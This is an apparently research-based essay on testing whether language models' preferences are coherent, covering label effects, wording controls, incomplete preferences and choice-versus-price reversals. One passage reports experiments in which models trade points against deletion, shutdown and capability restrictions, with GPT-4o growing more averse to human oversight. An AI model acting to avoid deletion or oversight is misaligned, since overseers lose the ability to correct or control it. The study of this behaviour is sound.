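In a stricter test, following a label can leave the model with less money. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, which exchange one for one. They also told the models that people treat the currencies differently, and gave examples such as preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Each model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with a 50% chance of 10 Tenits and a 50% chance of 10 Tanas. The sure amount was 10, 8 or 5. The currencies swapped roles in half of the 400 runs, so the sound of the names can't explain the results.

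The lottery always pays 10 units, and a unit is worth the same in either currency. When the sure amount was also 10 units, 37.5% of runs followed the popular label, taking the sure amount in the popular currency but not in the other, which lost no money. When the sure amount was 5 units, 17.0% of runs still followed the label, even though the sure amount was worth half as much as the lottery paid.

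Could the model have had a reason? If people like Tenits, a Tenit might be easier to spend, whatever the official exchange rate. Let one Tenit be worth r Tanas. A sure amount of s Tenits is then worth s·r, and the lottery is worth (10r + 10) / 2 on average, so the sure amount is better only if

s·r > 5r + 5

For 10 Tenits, any r above 1 is enough. For 8 Tenits, r must be above 5/3, a much larger premium than the examples in the prompt suggest. For 5 Tenits, no value of r works, because 5r is always less than 5r + 5. Someone who strongly disliked risk and thought Tanas almost worthless might still take the 5 Tenits, but the prompt describes the currencies as objectively equal.

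In a second study, Yechiam and Tarabeih changed the examples so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who treated the currencies as equal would make that choice, so the examples provide no evidence that Tenits are popular. The models followed the label about as strongly as before. In every run, GPT-4o's answer described the examples as showing a preference for the currency itself.

Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy human behaviour without working out what it implies. The result is suggestive, but the prompt still included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", and all four examples favoured the same currency, so the models had some basis for inferring that people liked it. A cleaner test would leave that statement out of the prompt.

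Their other studies used reports about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Models turned down more coin tosses after reading that people in an experiment had done so, and the size of the experiment, 43 or 10,583 participants, made no significant difference. After reading an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, GPT-4o weighted losses about 1.8 times as heavily as gains, compared with 1.04 times after an abstract that reported very little. But the prompt had told it to answer using only the information provided, so some of this effect comes from following instructions. Both models have long been outdated, and newer ones may do better.

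### Passing because of the wording

The same surface cues can make a model look more sensitive to amount than it is. In the simplest case, the model tends to pick the option with the larger number.

Length can have the same effect when the amount is expressed in words. In the happiness ladder, the higher tier has the longer sentence in 15 of the 21 pairs, so a model that always chose the longer sentence would be right 71% of the time. The tested models averaged 97.3% across all the ladders, so length can't be the main reason they did so well in direct comparisons. It could still explain some of the upward trend against fixed comparisons.

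Superlatives are harder to rule out, because the top two tiers of the happiness ladder depend on them. A model that responded to emphatic language would favour these tiers even if it did not respond to how happy the person was.

### Controls and their gaps

A tester can change the units so that the larger number describes the smaller amount. For example, one version can offer 20 minutes of happiness and another 600 seconds (10 minutes), each against the same alternative. A model that responds to duration should choose the 20 minutes more often, while one that responds to the number should choose the 600 seconds more often. Passing this test rules out a simple preference for large numbers, but a model can also fail it by converting the units badly.

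That risk is real for small models. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven open models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart but much less accurate when they were close. For Qwen3 4B Base, on pairs of metric lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in the model's leaning towards one answer. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76%. A tester should therefore use amounts that are far apart and ask the model separately which is larger.

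A tester can detect a habit of choosing the larger number, the longer sentence or the more emphatic one by using an attribute where more is worse, such as patients turned away. The ladders for debt and other harms already do this, but Ajayi and colleagues break down their results by model and topic, not by whether more is better. This control doesn't rule out a habit of choosing pleasant words over unpleasant ones, which gives the right answer for both happiness and debt. The tester can check for that habit by describing the prevention of harm. A drug that prevents unbearable pain is better than one that prevents mild pain, although its description contains the harsher word.

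Invented labels, such as the Tenit, remove the associations that familiar words bring from the training text, so the model has to rely on what the prompt says about the label's value. But the currency experiment shows that a few remarks in the prompt can easily give a new label an appeal of its own, so the tester should swap the labels between options. An invented label also doesn't control for a preference for larger numbers.

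Matching the sentences on length rules out only length as an explanation for the model's choice. Two 25-word sentences can still have completely different tones. Padding the shorter sentence can also add content, for example when the extra words describing a hotel's club mention breakfast.

Averaging over paraphrases reduces the effect of accidental differences in wording. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each new wording shifts the log-odds by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the true effect of amount is 0.6. If each amount is described by one sentence, the estimated difference between the two has a standard error of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71. The better option will then appear worse about 20% of the time, however many answers the tester collects. With ten sentences for each amount, this happens less than 0.5% of the time.

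Using the same sentences for both amounts is better still, because the effects of the wording cancel, except where wording and amount interact. But if one model writes every paraphrase and always describes larger amounts more enthusiastically, adding paraphrases will make the estimate more precise without removing that bias. The safest method is to write the sentences first and insert the amounts afterwards.

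That works for patients and minutes but not for intensity of happiness, because replacing "mild" with "overwhelming" changes both the amount and the wording. A tester can at most express each level in several unrelated ways, such as comparisons with other moments, descriptions of the person's behaviour or a rating the person gives, and check whether the order of the win rates stays the same.

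## When preferring less reflects a real value

If the win rate still falls as the amount rises after a tester has varied the wording, swapped the labels and collected plenty of answers, the chooser may prefer less of the attribute, or prefer more only up to a point. Several kinds of stable value can produce this result, and their patterns in the data differ.

### A best amount

A preference is single-peaked if there is a best amount and the chooser likes an option less the further it lies from that amount in either direction, as with sugar in a pudding. With satiation, value rises up to some amount and then stays level, as it does for a diner who has had enough and can leave the rest. Satiated preferences pass a test of monotonicity because value never falls as the amount increases, while single-peaked preferences fail it.

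A real peak in preference can stay the same even when other responses change. Researchers at the Monell Center put people on a low-sugar diet for three months. According to *Reduced dietary intake of simple sugars alters perceived sweet taste intensity*, in the third month the dieters rated puddings about 40% sweeter than a control group did, but no more or less pleasant. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that the dieters' preferred level of sweetness did not change either.

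If a chooser's preferences over a value ladder have a single peak, that peak should stay at the same tier when the fixed comparison is replaced. Under the logit rule, the replacement changes every gap in value by the same constant, so the whole curve moves up or down. A chooser who likes tier 5 best should also pick it over tier 7 when the two appear together. The models that Ajayi and colleagues tested nearly always picked the higher tier in such comparisons, so a best amount below the top tier can explain few of the dips in that study.

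### Thresholds

A chooser has a threshold if increasing an amount makes no difference until it reaches a certain level, where the choice changes all at once. For example, a haulier with a ten-tonne lorry gains nothing if engineers strengthen a bridge to carry eight tonnes instead of four, but gains a great deal if they raise the limit to twelve. A curve of preference against amount is flat, jumps at the threshold, and is flat again. The curve never falls, so a threshold is consistent with monotonicity, but it fails any test that requires every increase to strengthen the preference. Sampling error can also produce small dips in the flat parts of the measured curve.

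A sharp switch in someone's choices doesn't prove that their values have a threshold. Suppose a shopper can save £2 at a distant shop and dislikes every extra minute of walking equally. He will walk up to a certain distance and no further, so his choices switch abruptly even though his dislike grows steadily. Changing the stakes distinguishes this from a real threshold. The shopper will walk further to save £4, but a haulier who needs ten tonnes will still need ten tonnes if the toll changes.

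### What an amount suggests

A chooser may also treat the amount as evidence about something the description leaves out. Suppose one second-hand laptop in ten is faulty. Half the sellers of faulty laptops ask £100 and 5% ask £400, while 2% of the sellers of sound ones ask £100 and 20% ask £400. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a £100 laptop is faulty is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 74%

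and the same calculation for a £400 laptop gives about 3%. If a sound laptop is worth £600 to the buyer and a faulty one nothing, the £100 laptop leaves an average gain of about £59 and the £400 one about £184. This buyer should choose the dearer laptop, and still prefers to pay less. Inference of this kind predicts that the reversal will vanish once the chooser has the missing information. With a guarantee that both laptops work, the gains are £500 and £200.

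The refusals of free money that Cedro and colleagues observed may reflect a real value. The models decided for a user whether to accept money for waiting, walking, going hungry or taking an electric shock. Each of the six models undervalued or turned down payments for zero inconvenience in at least one scenario. When asked why, models often gave answers such as "It is suspicious that we are offered money at no waiting time". That suspicion is sensible, but the models expressed it after choosing, so it may not be why they refused. A model might also refuse an offer to delay an appointment by zero minutes just because the wording is strange. Explaining in the prompt why the money was on offer would help to distinguish suspicion from a reaction to the wording.

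In the same data, some models also tended to refuse at exactly €10, €100 and €1,000, most noticeably DeepSeek V3 when the user had to wait. This is hard to explain as inference, because a suspicious person has little reason to trust €99 or €101 more than €100. The models were more likely responding to how the number looks.

### Limits on trading and adding up

Some people hold that no quantity of a small good can make up for a grave harm. Given a choice between preventing one death and curing headaches, they choose the headaches 0% of the time, whether there are a thousand or a billion. Others object to weighing one person's costs against another person's benefits. In *The ethics of morphing*, Hare (2009) says that many influential philosophers accept such weighing only within one person's life, but argues that it is legitimate across lives too.

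These views produce flat curves, but a curve falls when someone morally objects to the increase itself. A woman who would give a stranger a kidney for nothing may refuse once the hospital offers her £5,000, because she objects to selling organs. Her willingness should drop as soon as the hospital offers any payment, and return if the payment goes to somebody else's charity without her involvement.

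Moral views can also conflict with the tester's choice of attribute. Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, notes that some theories, including standard forms of egalitarianism, sometimes reject the act with the best expected result for every single person. For an invented example, take an egalitarian who scores each outcome as the total benefit to two people minus half the gap between them:

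| Plan | Expected benefit to each person | Egalitarian's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Each person gets 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A coin gives one person 25 and the other nothing | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| A coin gives both people 25 or both nothing | 12.5 | 25 |

A tester who treats expected benefit as the attribute will record a failure when this chooser prefers the first plan to the second. Hare thinks such theories are mistaken, but a chooser who holds one is still consistent. The tester can detect the view by also offering the third plan. It gives each person the same prospects as the second, yet the egalitarian prefers it to the first.

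A model may refuse every payment it is offered without following a principle. In the experiments by Cedro and colleagues, Mixtral 8x22B accepted about €3 for a five-kilometre walk but refused €1,000 for a ten-kilometre one, and it is hard to think of a principle that forbids only the longer walk. The model also refused every payment up to €1,000 for any electric shock to the user, which may therefore not reflect a moral limit on trading pain for money, even though it looks like one.

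### Hare's two holidays

In all these cases the chooser has a definite preference. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes someone who has none. The usual illustration, which Doody, in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, sets out in detail, is a choice between a skiing holiday (A) and a beach holiday (B). A+ and B+ are the same holidays with a dollar added. Hare's chooser has these attitudes:

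1. She has no preference between A and B.
2. She prefers A+ to A, and B+ to B.
3. She has no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A.

Hare calls such an attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening". The third point separates it from indifference. If she were indifferent, A and B would be equally good to her, and adding a dollar to either would make her prefer it. Doody proves that no single scale fits her preferences. Suppose a number u measures how much she values each holiday, and u(A) = r. Since she prefers neither A nor B, u(B) must also be r. Since she prefers A+ to A, u(A+) must be greater than r, and therefore greater than u(B). But then she would prefer A+ to B, which contradicts the third point. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, because they don't rank A against B, even as equals.

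The puzzle arises when chance is involved. A fair coin toss decides which holiday voucher goes in the Larger box and which goes in the Regular box, and she can't see the result. Someone then adds a dollar to the Larger box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | A+ | B+ |
| Regular box | B | A |

The argument for taking the Larger box is that it offers better prospects. The Regular box gives equal chances of A and B, while the Larger box gives equal chances of A+ and B+, which are the same holidays with a dollar added. So she should take the extra dollar, which is the sugar of Hare's title.

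The opposing argument is that she has no preference between the boxes' contents, whichever way the coin landed. If it landed heads, she is choosing between A+ and B; if tails, between B+ and A. She already knows that seeing inside the boxes would leave her without a preference, so it is hard to see why she must take the Larger box.

Hare cautiously sides with the first argument and calls the resulting theory prospectism. It considers every complete ranking that respects the preferences she does have, and tells her to prefer an option if all those rankings favour it. Each ranking gives

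u(Larger) − u(Regular) = ½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)]

Both brackets are positive in every ranking, so she should take the Larger box even though no ranking of the holidays themselves is hers.

Critics reply that the Regular box is no worse whatever the coin did, and that it must be permissible to choose an option that is never worse. Part of their case is an analogy with ordinary dominance, where an option that is always at least as good is always permissible. Doody rejects the analogy, because two options with a gap between them are not equal in value, and then raises an objection that he thinks is stronger. Prospectism sometimes requires an option that can't turn out better than the alternative and might turn out worse. We can build such a case with a ten-sided die:

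| Roll | Larger box | Regular box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A+ | B |
| 5 to 8 | B+ | A |
| 9 or 10 | A | A+ |

She never prefers the Larger box's contents, and on a 9 or 10 she prefers the Regular box's. But the difference in expected utility is 0.2[u(A+) − u(A)] + 0.4[u(B+) − u(B)], which is positive in every ranking, so prospectism still requires the Larger box.

Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, favors the sweetened option for a different reason. He argues that first-order stochastic dominance should guide the choice between gambles even when some of the prizes can't be ranked against each other. In both tables, each chance of a prize in the Regular box can be paired with an equal chance in the Larger box of either the same holiday or the same holiday plus a dollar. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, argues that no decision theory for people who can't rank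 some prizes can satisfy several independently plausible constraints at once.

Incomplete preferences can also cause trouble over a sequence of choices. Someone with no preference between B and either A+ or A might swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending up a dollar worse off. Bradley argues in *Pick the sugar* that people with incomplete preferences can still be rational over a series of decisions. One way to avoid the loss is to remember having held A+ and refuse the second swap.

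### What a forced choice does to a gap

A chooser with a gap can't settle a forced choice by preference. If she tosses a mental coin each time, there is a one in four chance that she picks A over B and later B over A+. Since she also prefers A+ to A, her answers then look like a cycle, although she has never preferred less.

A language model at temperature 0 can produce an even more convincing false reversal, because it tends to repeat whatever answer an accident of phrasing gave it. Suppose a gap separates all seven tiers of a ladder from the fixed comparison, and the accidents are independent and equally likely to favour either side. Only 8 of the 128 possible answer patterns never switch from the ladder option to the comparison as the tier rises, so the model would fail strict monotonicity about 94% of the time.

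A tester can help distinguish a gap from indifference by comparing how often A+ beats A with how often it beats B. Under the logit rule, the two rates should be equal if A and B have the same value. With a gap, A+ might beat A 97% of the time but B only 50%. The test needs a large sample and isn't conclusive, because a chooser with complete preferences may be noisier when the options are very different. For that chooser, A+'s win rate over B should still rise above 50%, even if slowly, as the tester adds more sugar. Allowing "no preference" as an answer provides more evidence, though some respondents will use it to avoid thinking.

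Ajayi and colleagues write that they screened out the unusual cases for which they cite Hare. But they screened only the ladders and did not check for gaps between a ladder and its fixed comparisons. Such a gap is plausible between ten minutes of human happiness and the life of an alligator, because the two have so little in common.

Gaps might also help explain where reasoning failed to improve the results, since thinking longer doesn't help much if there is no ranking to find. With reasoning on, 89% of curves were monotone for outcomes about life and species, but only 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because there were so few ladders on religion and personal freedom.

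### Points against pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of thresholds in language models. It tested nine models on a game in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, with the goal of maximising points. In one version, picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain". In the other, picking 2 also brings pleasure. The prompt states the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or as one of eight labels, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" (for pain) or "exhilarating" (for pleasure). Each prompt ran 50 times at temperature 1. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model picked 3 all 50 times.

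They fitted a logistic curve to the choices and defined the switch point as the intensity at which the chance of picking 3 falls to half:

P(picking 3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁ · intensity))), so the switch point is −b₀ / b₁

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Cohere's Command R+ switched from mostly maximising points to mostly avoiding pain or seeking pleasure once the pain or pleasure was intense enough. The switch could be abrupt. Each extra step on the numerical pain scale multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of picking 3 by 0.06, compared with 0.90 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2, an older Google model, avoided pain at every intensity and almost never gave up a point for pleasure.

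At the top of the verbal scales, several responses turned back:

| Model and scale | Second-highest label | Highest label |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+, pain | Mostly avoided the pain | Went back to maximising points |
| GPT-4o, pleasure | Mostly took the pleasure | Took it about half the time |
| Claude 3 Opus, pleasure | Refused to play in 50 of 50 runs | Refused in 17 of 50 runs |

Keeling and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may not have read "excruciating" as worse than "extremely intense", perhaps because of the word "extremely". Or safety training may have interfered, since Claude 3 Opus sometimes associated great pleasure with addictive substances. The first explanation fits Command R+ better, because that model also traded points against pain on the numerical scale, and the paper reports no such return at the top of that scale. If the worst pain really deterred the model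 less, a pain of 10 should have had the same effect.

Mikaelson and colleagues used a version of this game that replaced pain with penalties such as deletion. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario showed a strong, orderly response. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded gradually to restrictions on its capabilities, and the other four responses were sharp switches, three of them in deletion scenarios. The gradual result is less certain because the prompt in their appendix describes the scale for capability restrictions as running from no shutdown time to the longest shutdown imaginable.

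They also tested whether the models avoided penalties only to keep earning points. If so, the penalties should matter less when the models are told that the round is the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and GPT-4o became more averse to human oversight, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep earning points. They see partial support in GPT-5, whose response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant. But its slope moved only from −0.20 to −0.16, and the final-round test used 10 answers per level instead of 50. With a fifth of the data, an effect of that size would probably have lost significance even if the model's behavior hadn't changed.

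None of these games varied the number of points, so the studies can't distinguish the shopper's kind of switch from the haulier's. If picking 3 earned ten points instead of three, a model that weighs pain against points should tolerate more pain before switching, while a model with a fixed rule against intense pain should switch at the same level of pain as before.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied the activations (the numbers a model computes between prompt and answer) of one model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, as it played the pain and pleasure game. From these activations, simple classifiers could tell pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly and estimate the stated intensity fairly well, but Bianco and Shiller did not test the classifiers on new prompts. Gemma also avoided the painful option almost entirely at every intensity, so any information about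 intensity in its activations had little effect on its choices.

They then changed the activations directly, pushing them along the line from the average pain prompt to the average pleasure prompt. At one layer, a strong push towards pleasure raised the preference for 2 over 3 from about 78% to 90%, and an equally strong push towards pain lowered it to 42%. The drop to 42% is odd if the line represents pain, because picking 2 avoids the pain in the pain prompts. A simpler explanation is that the line may partly represent which digit the extra clause mentioned, since the pleasure prompts attach that clause to picking 2 and the pain prompts attach it to picking 3. Attaching the pain to 2 in half the prompts would test this.

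*The Pain Axis* (2026) added a direction associated with pain to the activations of three Qwen 2.5 models, rather than using descriptions, and tested whether the models would make harmful choices. The researchers had first fine-tuned the models to stop them answering that an AI feels no pain, so the results may not apply to the public versions. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) re-examined the work and found that the conclusion depended on what the other option was. When it was a button that turned on a desk lamp, the pain direction led to harmful choices far more often than a sadness direction did, by 22 to 68 percentage points in one version. When it was a switch connected to nothing, the gap was between almost zero and about 11 points, so either comparison alone would have been misleading.

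### Checking that a peak is real

If a peak or a threshold reflects the chooser's values, it should stay in place when the tester rewords the prompt or reverses the order of the options, and it should appear when the option is compared with several different alternatives. Many of the prices that Cedro and colleagues measured changed when the prompt was reworded or translated. Llama 3.3 70B accepted an hour's wait for about €1 when the prompt was in English but refused even €1,000 when it was in Chinese. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, putting the request in the first person raised the price from €0.20 to €1.19.

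Keeling and colleagues argue that a model may have a detailed representation of pain or pleasure even if its switch point moves with the prompt, because it may hold several partial representations and use different ones in different contexts. That may be right, but the price the model puts on an hour's wait still isn't a stable value, since a user who wrote in another language would get a different decision.

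The reasons a chooser gives should also fit its choices, but agreement alone is weak evidence. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating, and that encouraging or discouraging prompts shifted the ratings. When wording can influence both the stated reason and the choice, they may agree even if neither reflects a lasting preference. A reason is more useful when it predicts something the tester hasn't yet observed.

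We can try these checks on an invented curve. A model chooses between a free clinic and a new swimming pool, and the number of patients the clinic treats varies across questions from 20 to 120 a day. Each figure comes from 400 independent answers, half with the clinic listed first and half with the pool first, so the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points.

| Condition | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
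|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, against the pool | 35% | 52% | 68% | 74% | 55% | 31% |
| New wording, against the pool | 33% | 54% | 66% | 75% | 57% | 30% |
| Original wording, against a bus route | 19% | 33% | 49% | 56% | 35% | 17% |
| Twenty minutes guaranteed per patient, against the pool | 36% | 55% | 69% | 79% | 84% | 88% |

The first row fails the monotonicity test badly. The peak remains at 80 patients under the new wording, so the original sentences probably didn't cause it. It also remains there when the clinics are compared with the bus route instead of the pool. That change lowers the log-odds by about 0.8 in every column, as expected if the model values the route more than the pool and values each clinic the same in both comparisons.

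The model's stated reason is that a clinic with 120 patients a day would have to rush them. If that is correct, guaranteeing each patient twenty minutes should remove the fall in preference, and in the last row it does. The model therefore has no best number of patients. It prefers that more people be treated, but above about 80 it treats a higher number as a sign of worse care. The guarantee barely affects the results for smaller clinics, which fits this explanation because they would not be expected to rush. A direct choice between the clinics with 80 and 120 patients, without the guarantee, would be another check. The log-odds in the first row are 1.05 and −0.80, so the model should pick the smaller clinic about 86% of the time. If it usually picked the larger one, its answers would conflict and the explanation would be doubtful.

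If the preference had peaked at 40 in one wording and at 100 in another, that would have suggested that the model was responding to the wording. If the preference had still fallen with the guarantee in place, the stated reason would have been wrong or incomplete, and the tester would have needed a new explanation and a way to test it.

### Explaining a failure after the fact

A tester can find a reason for almost any dip. The larger clinic might suggest crowding, an epidemic, or a city that neglects its hospitals. If the tester accepts any such reason, no set of answers can count as incoherent, so the test measures nothing.

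The explanations differ in how much they rule out. Six amounts can be ranked in 720 ways, of which one is monotone and 32 have a single peak, so allowing for a best amount still excludes more than 95% of rankings. Predicting in advance that the peak will be at the fourth amount leaves 10 rankings, and a random ranking would match that prediction about 1.4% of the time. A tester who may invent a separate inference for each amount can fit all 720 rankings.

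Keeling and colleagues offer a different hypothesis for each of four results. They attribute the avoidance of pain to training for harmlessness, the preference for points over pleasure to training for helpfulness, the odd results at the top of the scales to misread labels, and the stronger response to pain than to pleasure to a Western attitude with roots in Calvinism. Each hypothesis is reasonable, but together they could explain nearly any pattern of results, and the experiment tested none of them.

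The remedy is to write down the explanation for the dip after the first batch of answers, along with a result that would refute it, and then collect a second batch. Until the explanation passes that test, the dip should still count as a failure. It also helps to examine some curves that passed, because a tester who looks for hidden inferences only in the failures will miss cases where an inference made a model look more orderly than it is.

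## Whether the same ordering shows up in prices, concrete cases and effort

A tester who rewords a prompt, or replaces the swimming pool with a bus route, is still asking the model to choose between two options. The tester can also change the task by asking the model to price each clinic, state a general principle, or do work that would pay for one of the clinics. Procedure invariance requires a preference to stay the same whichever method the tester uses, whereas description invariance concerns only the wording of the options.

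The format of a question can by itself produce a perfectly monotone ordering. Suppose a model, asked what a clinic is worth, multiplies the number of patients by $1,000. Its prices will rise with every extra patient, but this may show only that the model can multiply. GPT-5 nano did something similar in the experiment by Marks and Vollberg when it gave sums of money as its ratings. If the model in the clinic example also chooses the larger clinic and advises a town council to build it, the case for a real preference is stronger, since multiplication doesn't explain those answers.

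### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known failure of procedure invariance comes from two psychologists. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of bets like this one:

- P bet: 99% chance of winning $4, 1% chance of losing $1
- $ bet: 33% chance of winning $16, 67% chance of losing $2

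The average payouts are almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of the 173, 127 (73%) gave the $ bet the higher price in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. Across six pairs, the answers divided like this:

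| | Priced the P bet higher | Priced the $ bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | a = 8.5% | b = 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | c = 3.1% | d = 45.9% |

To see whether slips could explain this, suppose the P bet is truly preferred in a share p of cases, and that students make slips at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Whatever the two rates are,

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

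The figures in the table give about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The nearest possible value, p = 0.5, would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but one was nearly 14 times as common as the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downwards, but not by enough, for the odds and the possible loss, whereas a choice has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this. The larger the $ bet's prize was compared with the P bet's, the more people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes was almost unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). The sizes of the losses affected choices but not prices. Psychologists later used the term scale compatibility for the idea that people give more weight to an attribute when it resembles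 the response scale, so they give more weight to dollar amounts when they answer in dollars.

How often reversals occur also depends on whether people name a selling price or a buying price. In the first experiment, selling prices for the $ bets averaged $3.56 more than the bets' average payout. In the second, people named the most they would pay to play. These prices were slightly below the average payout, and reversals were less frequent.

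In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and two chances to reconsider. Six still made the reversal every time they could, and another five made it sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed 11 students and pressed them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion, three more did after hearing how someone could exploit their answers to take points from them repeatedly, and two refused. One student explained that the $ bet's worth had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". The value people give a dinnerware set also changes when they see it alone.

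### Noise that differs between choices and prices

A gap between choices and prices doesn't always mean that preferences have changed. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that the two methods may be noisy to different degrees and that people differ from one another. Here is an invented population in which everyone has a stable preference:

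| Group | Share of people | Choose the safer bet | Price the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the safer bet | 60% | 95% | 55% |
| Prefer the riskier bet | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 69% | 35% |

Each group favours the same bet under both methods, and yet most people choose the safer bet and most price the riskier one higher.

O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of choices and prices are consistent with stable preferences, and compared them with the results of 323 earlier experiments. Even under their strictest assumptions, they could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of the experiments. In newer data that link each person's choices to their prices, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments, though a rejection could also mean that their assumptions about noise were wrong. The rejections had no common direction,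 with choices more cautious than prices in about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest.

This weakens the usual claim that people are more cautious when they choose than when they price, but it doesn't explain away the 1971 results. Differences in noise would not easily account for a larger prize changing prices but not choices. The pattern also appears outside gambles. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports that people tended to choose payments with shorter delays but put higher values on payments with longer delays.

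### The same test on four language models

A single model asked the same question many times is more like one person than a population, so differences between people can't explain its reversals. In 2026, an experimenter ran the test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The test used 28 pairs that set a likely modest prize against an unlikely large one, and eight pairs in which one bet dominated the other. For each pair, the model answered three questions in separate conversations, one about which bet it preferred and two about the selling price it would put on each bet. With three prompt formats, the lowest and highest reasoning settings and ten samples per question in each condition, the total was 36 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 25,920 calls.

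Let q be the share of answers that choose the likelier bet. Let v be the chance that a price drawn at random from the model's answers for that bet is higher than one drawn for the other, with ties split evenly. The rate of inconsistency is then

q(1 − v) + (1 − q)v

Suppose a model chooses the likelier bet eight times out of ten, prices it higher 30% of the time and ties 10% of the time. Then q = 0.8, v = 0.35, and the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. With the main prompt format, the averages across the four models were:

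| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likelier bet, priced the other higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the other bet, priced the likelier one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |

The totals are hard to interpret on their own, because a model that answered at random would score 50%, and one that favoured the likelier bet 80% of the time under both methods would still score 32%. The difference between the first two rows is more informative. It equals q − v, and sampling error is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Like people, the models chose the likelier bet more often than they priced it higher. The gap was 29 percentage points at the lowest setting and 20 at the highest.

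A gap that large can occur without a reversal. For example, a model that chooses a bet 90% of the time and prices it higher 60% of the time favours it under both methods. In a true reversal, q and v fall on opposite sides of 50%, and the averages don't show how many pairs did this.

All four models were more consistent at the highest reasoning setting. Scale compatibility could explain the remaining inconsistency. The several orderings that Chawla and colleagues propose could also explain it, if asking for a price brings up a different ordering than asking for a choice. The models may also have learned the pattern from decades of articles about this experiment. Testing them on bets in an unfamiliar form would help to check this.

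### Why the dominance checks came out well

On the eight pairs with a dominant gamble, the rate of inconsistency was low. To see why, suppose a chance p of winning x is worth p^a · x, where a is the weight on probability. An 80% chance of $5 then beats a 20% chance of $20 if (0.8 / 0.2)^a > 20 / 5, which is true only when a is above 1. If choosing puts a at 1.2 and pricing puts it at 0.8, the values are:

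| Pair | When choosing (a = 1.2) | When pricing (a = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $5, or 20% chance of $20 | $3.83 against $2.90 | $4.18 against $5.52 |
| 80% chance of $5, or 70% chance of $5 | $3.83 against $3.26 | $4.18 against $3.76 |

The first pair reverses. The second can't reverse for any positive weight, because nothing has to be given up to get the better chance.

A test without a trade-off can show that a model gives each attribute some weight in the right direction, but not that the weights stay the same across formats. This applies to the portfolios on which twelve models scored perfectly, and to direct comparisons between the tiers of a value ladder. A model could pass all these tests in both choices and prices, yet its choices could still rank options differently from its prices whenever the options' attributes conflict. Exchange rates between lives in different countries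 always involve such conflicts, so they are far more likely than a dominance score to depend on how the tester asks.

Prices can disagree even with other prices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a user's tastes to six models and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One was the most the user would pay for an item. The other was how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another. If U(x) is what item x is worth in dollars and p and q are the listed prices of x and y, the answer to the question about the two offers should be

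[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

For example, a user who would pay $300 for a flight that costs $250 and $260 for one that costs $200 would gain $50 from the first and $60 from the second. The second flight could therefore cost $10 more before the user stopped preferring it. Even after averaging repeated answers, Ford and colleagues found large discrepancies, particularly between the two kinds of question. They note that answers can rank every offer consistently and still disagree about the dollar amounts.

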